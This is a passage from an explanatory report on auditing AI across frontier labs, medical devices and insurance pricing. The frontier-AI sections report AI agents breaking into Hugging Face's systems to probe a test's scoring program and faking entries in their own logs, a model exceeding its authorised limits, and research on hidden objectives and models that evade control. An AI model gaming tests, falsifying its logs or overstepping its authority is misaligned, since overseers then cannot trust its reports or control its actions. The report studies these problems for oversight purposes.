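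AAL-3 auditors would have to rule out major training runs that a company hasn't disclosed. This requires compute accounting, which means tracking what the company's chips were doing and checking that the total adds up. Brundage and colleagues consider this technically difficult, and auditors at lower levels mostly have to accept the company's figures. AAL-3 also includes comprehensive research on the models' internal computation, which nobody yet knows how to do for a whole model. Software exists that lets outsiders run tests without exposing the company's secrets, but researchers had tried it only on small systems not in commercial use.

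AAL-4 is stricter still, because auditors assume that a well-funded company will take any opportunity to cheat. They would destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to verifying arms control treaties and consider it infeasible today.

The higher levels mainly reduce how much the auditor has to rely on what the company says. That helps with most claims, but an honest company may not know that its model has a hidden objective, and complete access to its records would not necessarily reveal one. An AAL-4 audit could therefore rule out deception by the company but fail to detect that its model is deceptive.

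Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that do such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. However, they place their own industry's best work at the lowest of the four levels.

### Why an auditor would examine the whole company

An auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the company's overall risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

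- The company has other models. Its public chatbot may be well behaved while an internal model with broader permissions is not.
- The system changes after the audit. The weights may stay the same while the company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool.
- Safe parts can form an unsafe whole. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still do harm when other software chains many of its actions together.
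- Security may be uneven. Someone who steals the weights from a poorly protected training cluster can run the model without the safeguards that the auditor tested.

The first two are also sampling problems. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for the system and configuration the auditor tested, so the auditor needs company records to know what else is in use. At AAL-2, an auditor would also compare statistical signatures of the tested and deployed models to confirm they are the same. Much of the evidence about the organisation therefore makes outcome testing more informative.

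The last two require different evidence. Testing a chatbot, however extensively, would not reveal that too many employees can copy its weights. An auditor would have to examine the security arrangements and ask staff whether they follow them.

### A shelved release and an investigation

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI ran these tests itself, so this wasn't an audit, but it shows that a developer can decide against releasing a model without knowing why it exceeded its authority. The cause matters more once the developer retrains the model, because a better score could mean that the problem has gone or that the model has learned to behave well in those tests.

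Two months earlier, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. It was already known that a serious failure had occurred, so they needed to find out how and why. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, so they relied mostly on records. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

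Judging from the records, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. The break-in alone could not have revealed such a motive. This interpretation depends partly on the chains of thought being faithful, but the messages are probably stronger evidence because other agents read and acted on them.

Because all the records came from OpenAI, the investigators also had to check whether they were complete. OpenAI had found the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could easily leave out agents that behaved differently. After METR pointed out such limitations, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts (some already in the first set) from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. It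 concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

METR estimates that over 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, though it found only small and obvious cases. Auditors of AI agents can therefore no longer assume that a system leaves its own log unedited, as an insurer's claims system normally does. The transcripts were also so long that METR had to delegate most of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes that METR sometimes didn't notice for a while.

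OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions in advance. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation should also look for root causes, for example in specific parts of a model's training. METR had detailed records of what the agents did, but it would have needed records of how OpenAI built the agents to explain why they were inclined to act that way.

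### What Illinois will require

These assessments were all voluntary. On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Similar laws in California and New York do not require them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect in 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028.

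The yearly audit checks a large developer's compliance, largely with a safety framework that the developer writes itself. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the subjects that the framework must address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to delay the release if the score is too high. An auditor could check that the developer ran the test, recorded the score and followed its own rule, but these checks would not show that the test was any good or that the model is safe.

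The Illinois audit mainly checks the company's conduct. It supports claims about a model's behaviour only as far as the framework contains testable promises about that behaviour. A developer could cover every required subject and still set thresholds that are easy to meet. But the audit could expose a company that skips its own tests, which the public currently has little way to find out.

The developer also has to hire the auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who get most of their income from a few large clients. In California, two bills introduced in 2025 addressed the supply of auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency.

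### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which AI developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

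More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its conditions include full editorial control for evaluators and no other significant business between them and the company they assess. Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, seems to fail the second condition. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation.

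Editorial control has also been contentious. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that in early October both developers were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

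OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most direct search for hidden objectives, in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them or their successors under control. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the four claims they will assess: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

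An auditor would be more confident that a model has no hidden objective if all four claims held up than if the model only passed the tests. But the four checks aren't independent, since a model that could hide its reasoning and recognise a test might pass all of the last three. The training records may be the most valuable evidence because a model can't change its past training by behaving well, although people may not recognise which parts of that training encouraged subversion.

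The other organisations have narrower tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will examine models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment and controls its report. However, OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

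Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees it hasn't approved. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise.

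Employees may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

Apollo and Transluce secured the right to explain publicly how these restrictions affect their conclusions, so readers should be able to see what the assessors took on trust. The pilots resemble AAL-2 in their access to internal material, but each covers only a small part of the company, and Transluce's six weeks is shorter than the months an AAL-2 audit takes. An AAL-3 auditor could examine any area of concern and interview anyone relevant. The January estimate that AAL-3 audits might be feasible by early 2027 now looks optimistic,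 because OpenAI still decides whether to grant each request for more access.

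## Medicine: trials, validation and monitoring after approval

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used these examples to argue against a general requirement that medical AI systems be explainable. Medicine accepts a treatment if trials show that patients do better with it, and London thinks opaque systems should be judged the same way.

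London also argues that a convincing explanation can keep a bad treatment in use. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because a theory implied that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people given the supplements developed more lung cancer and died more often than the control group.

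Unlike a drug, which contains the same molecule in every hospital, an AI system receives inputs that depend on local scanners and record-keeping, and its vendor can change it with an update. A new drug also usually has to improve patients' health in a trial, whereas an AI system may be used on patients after a test of how well it labels old scans. London wants developers to validate each system for a specific task, on data from several settings, and then compare it with standard care in a prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. His argument therefore mainly supports using opaque systems that have this evidence.

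### Believing a prediction and acting on it

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend opaque medical systems with computational reliabilism, the view that a reliable process can justify belief in its results. But they distinguish believing an output from acting on it. Suppose an algorithm correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups are putting safety first, and the algorithm's accuracy doesn't settle which is right.

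An accurate prediction can lead to the wrong action. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The most accurate was a neural network, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. In the hospital records, patients with asthma did die less often, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the patients who most needed treatment.

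Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London instead argues that the network correctly estimated the risk of death under usual care and that hospitals should use it only to estimate that risk. Either way, ordinary outcome testing would have missed the problem, because a held-out test set from the same records would have confirmed the low scores. A trial in which the scores determined patients' care could have exposed it, but would have put patients at risk. The easiest safeguard would probably have been a plausibility check by a doctor who saw the low scores for patients with asthma and knew why they were low.

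Durán and Jongsma are sceptical of tools that explain an opaque system by building a simpler model of it. They argue that a doctor has no reason to believe the simpler model is faithful unless someone has checked that too. They also call transparency necessary but not sufficient for establishing that a system is reliable. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that trust doesn't require transparency.

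*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* responds to such scepticism by arguing that an approximate explanation can still help clinicians understand how a system tends to behave, and can improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI. Some of London's critics add that patients benefit only if doctors interpret the output well, so a less accurate system that doctors understand might lead to better health than a more accurate opaque one. This may be true of some systems. Because it is a claim about outcomes, a trial could test it by giving some doctors the explanations and others only the output. The critics' argument is a better reason to test systems together with their users than to require an explanation in every case.

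### Why accuracy does not travel

The same system can work well in one hospital and produce mostly false alarms in another. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. The table shows a system with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, used on 10,000 people.

| Prevalence (share who have the disease) | People with the disease | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
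|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 100 | 90 | 990 | 8 percent |
| 10 percent | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 50 percent |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule:

chance that an alarm is right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The system is 90 percent accurate in both rows. A vendor could test it at a specialist clinic, where one patient in ten has the disease, and truthfully report that half its alarms are right. In a screening programme where one person in 100 has the disease, most alarms would be wrong, as most flags were in the example of police using the classifier of "criminal" faces.

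A hospital that knows its own prevalence can adjust for this effect. But sensitivity and specificity can also differ between hospitals. Measuring that difference requires external validation, which means testing the system on people or sites whose data were not used to build it.

A well-known failure of this kind involved a sepsis warning model from Epic, whose software manages patient records in many American hospitals. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and obtained an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 18 percent of stays but still missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, and only 12 percent of the alerts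 were right. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, only 183 triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics promptly, so doctors learned little from the model that they hadn't already noticed.

Wong and colleagues needed the model's scores and the patients' records, but not the model's internals. Hospitals had been using the model for years, and many of them could have run the same test. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training may well improve the results, but it also makes one hospital's validation weaker evidence about another hospital's version.

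An image model can fail in a new hospital because it learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a neural network on X-rays from two American institutions. About 34 percent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, and about 1 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health did. A network that could identify an image's source could therefore predict pneumonia fairly well without using any information about the lungs.

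The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University. Zech and colleagues also showed that a network could identify the source of an image almost perfectly, and that sorting the images by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. The external test revealed the drop, but only these further experiments suggested a cause. An auditor with outside-the-box access could have suspected the shortcut from the two institutions' pneumonia rates before running any test.

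### A randomised trial in breast screening

External validation measures whether a system's answers are correct, but not whether using it improves care. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) comes much closer to the kind of evidence London wants. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) report the trial's main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

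The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers provide the ground truth that a test on old mammograms often lacks.

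| Result | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers and colleagues designed MASAI as a non-inferiority trial. It had to show that AI-supported screening led to no more than 20 percent more interval cancers than standard screening, a margin fixed in advance. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so the AI group met the standard. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* highlights the 12 percent fall in interval cancers, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size. The trial also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, so a health service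 short of radiologists would have good reason to adopt the system even if its results only equalled those of standard screening.

The rise in sensitivity looks more impressive and is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), but its meaning is less clear. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The figures in the table imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, which is 76 more, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. The two groups should have had about the same number of cancers at the start, so most of the extra ones would probably not have been found within two years under standard screening. Most were small invasive cancers. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and the interval cancer results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

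Screening also needs very high specificity because few of the women screened have cancer. In the AI group, cancer was found in only about 8 in 1,000. With a specificity of 98.5 percent, about 30 percent of the women called back for further tests had cancer. With the same sensitivity but a specificity of 90 percent, that share would have been only about 6 percent.

MASAI provides strong evidence about average performance without anyone needing to know how the AI system produced its scores. It tested the system together with the radiologists, so its results reflect any tendency they had to trust the system too much. The results may not hold for other software, or in countries where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. They appeared more than three years after the last woman enrolled, and vendors can replace software in much less time. By the rule of three, a failure that never occurred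 among the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group could still affect up to about one woman in 18,000, assuming that somebody would have recognised it.

### What the FDA asks before an AI device reaches patients

Few AI devices have been through a trial like MASAI, and American law doesn't generally require one. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) summarises a study that counted 331 authorisations in 2025.

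The FDA divides devices into three classes by risk, and most AI devices belong to the middle one. They usually reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not make the new device less safe or effective. A new device of low or moderate risk that has no suitable predicate can go through De Novo review. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which normally requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

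For example, the maker of a system that flags pneumonia on X-rays might choose an older pneumonia detector as the predicate, measure the new system's sensitivity and specificity on X-rays that experts had labelled, and show that they were at least as good as the older detector's. This is outcome testing, and it can support a claim about average performance on similar X-rays. But regulators may have cleared the older detector by comparing it with a still older one, so a device can be equivalent to its predicate without anyone having shown that either device improves patients' health.

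FDA clearance applies to one version of a device, and a significant change normally requires a new submission. To avoid this, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. A plan might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, provided that sensitivity stays above 90 percent on a set of images kept out of training.

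The first of these plans appeared as early as 2020, years before Congress authorised them, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. Tests of one version are only indirect evidence about the next, and the plans are a sensible way to deal with that problem. But they depend on the manufacturer running the agreed tests honestly and not reusing the same test images until the system has, in effect, been tuned to them.

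In January 2026, the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software that is a medical device in its own right, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. Manufacturers still have to support their claims, but they have less official guidance on how to do so.

### How much evidence authorised devices carry

A 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, cited by Konrad and colleagues, examined the public documents for 692 FDA-authorised AI devices. Only 9.0 percent of the documents contained a prospective study for monitoring the device after it went on sale. Detailed results of performance studies appeared in 46.1 percent, and only 3.6 percent reported the race or ethnicity of the people studied. For most of these devices, an outside auditor therefore can't use the public documents to check whether the device works equally well for different ethnic groups.

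Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, looked at 903 devices. They found a reported clinical performance study for 505 of them (56 percent). Twelve of those studies were randomised.

Both reviews relied on public summaries, and manufacturers often give the FDA more than they publish. The figures are therefore better evidence of what hospitals and outside auditors can see than of what the FDA saw. A missing monitoring study doesn't mean that a device works badly or that nobody is watching it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres like hers scrutinise AI tools closely. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but in her experience "that's not always happening". Smaller hospitals presumably have fewer people to notice when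 a product stops working well.

### Decision support and the doctor who checks the reasons

Some software can advise doctors without FDA review because Congress exempted certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device in 2016. Software that analyses medical images or signals doesn't qualify (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). Among other conditions, the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely mainly on the software (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026).

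Under the exemption, a doctor's review of the reasons therefore replaces the FDA's review of the results. A program that recommends a drug and shows the guideline and test results it relied on might qualify, but a neural network that reads X-rays can't, however good its explanations are.

The FDA's current guidance on clinical decision support software dates from 6 January 2026 and replaced a 2022 version. It is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA won't enforce its device requirements against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). Arnold & Porter points out that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*,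 Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call it unusual for the FDA to make changes this large without asking for public comment. They also note that the guidance never mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

The exemption is a good safeguard only if doctors notice bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Of the 40 suggested ratings, 12 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

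The exemption excludes images such as mammograms, and the radiologists saw a rating without any reasons. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge from written cases whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when the model also showed a heat map of the parts of the X-ray behind its answer.

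Some of the advice came from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. This advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The biased models' heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, but clinicians mostly didn't act on this clue that something was wrong.

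This is fairly good evidence that heat maps are a weak defence against a biased model. It is less clear what it implies for exempt software, which might give reasons a doctor can look up, such as a guideline and a blood test. Both experiments also used artificial cases, and doctors might take more care with real patients. But wrong advice was much more common in the experiments than it would be from a good product, and doctors who see a mistake only once in several hundred cases could well be less alert to it.

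### Generative AI and the return of the licensing exam

The FDA has no guidance specific to generative AI, which produces open-ended output such as text. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. In August, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

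The paper proposes judging risk by how far the software directs or replaces a clinician's decision and how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. Software that summarises a patient's notes would usually rank low on the first scale, while software that changes a drug dose by itself would rank near the top. The evidence required could rise with the risk, but Covington notes that the paper doesn't specify how much each level would need.

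Because nobody can test every input, the FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach modelled on how clinicians qualify. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. Benchmarking would test a device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour, communication and ability to handle new situations. Clinical confirmation would then test it in real or realistic conditions. Evidence for the second stage could come from old patient records, a prospective study, or shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside normal care without affecting it.

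This resembles the comparison with surgeons and has the same weakness, because an AI system's exam result is a poor guide to its performance on untested tasks. Clinical confirmation is a better safeguard than the exam because it can include the doctors or patients who will use the device. But shadow deployment can't show how they respond to the device's advice, since nobody acts on it.

Many generative devices will run on another company's general-purpose model, so the device's manufacturer may know little about how that model was built. The paper suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information with the FDA, which would keep it confidential but use it when reviewing devices. This would give the regulator some outside-the-box access that the manufacturer lacks. The manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished device and would need a way to find out when the underlying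 model changed.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) lists possible forms of monitoring, including repeated benchmarking and regular review of a sample of outputs by clinicians. Reviewing samples would work well for common errors. But if a device gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, and clinicians review 1,000 conversations a month, they will see no examples of it in about 90 percent of months.

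By November the FDA had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, offering competing advice. The agency has also started a pilot called TEMPO, which lets some companies collect data from real use without premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

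## Insurance: rate review, discrimination testing and claims decisions

In many American states, an insurer has to show the regulator how it calculates its prices as well as what it charges. The regulator can then ask the insurer to justify each characteristic that raises or lowers a premium. This is much closer to step-by-step verification than the FDA's usual review of an X-ray model, but it works only if the pricing model is simple enough to examine part by part.

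### Reviewing a price one variable at a time

State laws typically forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. A price difference is unfairly discriminatory in this sense if a difference in expected cost does not justify it. An insurer may charge a 19-year-old driver twice as much as a 45-year-old if the younger driver's expected claims and expenses are about twice as high. Charging them the same could be unfair to the older driver. States also ban insurers from basing prices on some characteristics, such as race, regardless of the cost data.

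State regulators coordinate their work through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which adopted a white paper on reviewing pricing models in 2021. NAIC (2025) includes it in a draft manual for its own reviewers. According to the white paper, most models for pricing car and home insurance were then generalised linear models (GLMs). A typical one looks like this:

ln(expected claims) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + β<sub>k</sub>x<sub>k</sub>

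Each x describes one characteristic of the customer, and the insurer estimates each β from past claims. Because the left side is a logarithm, each characteristic multiplies the expected claims by a fixed factor. Suppose the base premium is $800, the factor for drivers under 25 is 1.5 and the factor for city drivers is 1.2. A city driver under 25 pays $800 × 1.5 × 1.2 = $1,440.

A regulator can question the factor of 1.5 by itself. The white paper recommends checking that each input is related to expected losses or expenses, that state law allows it, and that the insurer can explain a changed premium to the customer. It also warns that a GLM treats its data as fully credible, however little there is. If only 40 drivers under 25 had ever bought the policy, the model would still produce a factor for them, and the regulator would have to check the margin of error to see that it was close to a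 guess.

Insurers and regulators have disagreed about how good a reason an insurer must give for using a rating factor. NAMIC (2020), a trade association of insurers, objected that a draft of the white paper told regulators to require a causal or intuitive reason for every factor. The actuarial profession's standard on risk classification doesn't require proof that a factor causes claims. Credit history, for example, predicts car insurance claims, but researchers disagree about why.

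Asking for a reason tests whether each variable is plausible. This can expose chance correlations, which become more likely as insurers search through more outside data. But the test is fairly weak, because people can think of a reason for almost any pattern once they have seen it.

### Why the method strains

A random forest estimates a customer's claims by averaging the predictions of many decision trees, often hundreds. The driver's age may appear in thousands of branches and have a different effect in each, so there is no single factor of 1.5 for a regulator to ask about. NAIC says some of its questions about GLMs may not apply to other models. For example, not all models produce p-values. NAIC (2023) has separate guidance on generalised additive models, which can replace a fixed factor with a curve. A regulator can still read the curve, but a neural network has nothing comparable.

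Many state insurance departments have no actuaries of their own, so the NAIC reviews models for them on request. Its draft manual limits each state to two new models a month and generally restricts reviews to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors operating in ten or more states. Some states have only 30 days to respond to a filing.

However many reviewers there were, they could approve every input to a model and still miss the inputs' combined effect. A customer's postcode, credit history and type of car might each predict claims but together act as a proxy for race. The manual for the NAIC's staff rules out any separate analysis of whether a model is correlated with characteristics that are unlawful to use, or affects some groups more than others, and leaves legal compliance to the states.

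### Colorado's law and its missing test

Colorado's SB 21-169, passed in 2021, covers insurers' use of external consumer data, such as credit scores and shopping patterns, and of algorithms that rely on such data. Under the statute, an insurer discriminates unfairly if these tools correlate with a protected characteristic and produce a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that characteristic that exceeds what losses and underwriting costs reasonably explain.

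Colorado's main regulation, the Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), applies to individual life insurance, private car insurance and health benefit plans. It originally covered only life insurance, and it still leaves out homeowners' insurance, which the Division's *SB21-169 and Life Insurance* (2023) lists among the lines the underlying law covers. Car and health insurers have had to provide evidence of compliance on request since 1 July 2026, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025). The Casualty Actuarial Society notes that the regulation also counts telematics, which records how a customer drives, as external data. Most of the regulation's requirements concern how the company governs its models and documents what it does.

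The Division proposed an outcome test for life insurers in 2023. Insurers would have compared approval rates and premiums for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with those for white applicants, after adjusting for a few factors such as age and tobacco use. They would have tested individual variables only if they found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approvals or 5 percent in premiums.

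Colorado has not adopted this test or any other. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that life, car and health insurers don't have to describe quantitative testing in their annual reports until the Division adopts rules for it. Colorado therefore still supervises insurers mainly through their documents, although its law goes further towards outcome testing than any other state's.

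### Guessing race from a name and address

Insurers often don't know their customers' race, so they would have to infer it before running such a test. Troutman (2023) describes the method in the Colorado draft, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which uses names and location. For each racial group r, it combines the customer's surname s, first name f and neighbourhood g:

P(r | s, f, g) ∝ P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r)

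The sign ∝ means that the analyst rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose there are only two groups, and half the people with the customer's surname are Black and half are white. The customer's first name is twice as common among Black people, but a white person is four times as likely to live in the customer's neighbourhood. The scores are 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1 for Black and 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2 for white, so the estimated probability that the customer is Black is one third. The formula assumes that names and neighbourhood are independent within each group, which isn't quite true.

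In *Using the Census Bureau's surname list to improve estimates of race/ethnicity and associated disparities* (2009), Elliott and colleagues tested an earlier version of BIFSG, which did not use first names, on 1.9 million health plan members. Its estimates had an overall correlation of 0.76 with the race members reported, and an AUC of 0.93, but it did not reliably identify Native American and multiracial people. In *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), Debevoise objects that BIFSG would introduce "a significant error rate" and says it was unclear whether Colorado still meant to require it.

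Such errors can hide a real difference. Suppose 75 percent of applicants labelled Black and 5 percent of those labelled white are Black, and everyone else is white. If the errors are otherwise random, the measured gap is 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70 times the true one. A true gap of seven percentage points in approval rates would then be measured as 4.9 points, just under Colorado's proposed threshold.

The errors can also exaggerate a difference. The method identifies Black customers most easily in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If those customers are poorer than other Black customers and insurers reject them more often, the test will partly measure the effect of income. An auditor could estimate the size and direction of the error by comparing the labels with the race that some customers agree to report, though those customers may not be typical. Without such a check, a result close to the threshold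 is weak evidence either way.

### New York, the NAIC and Europe

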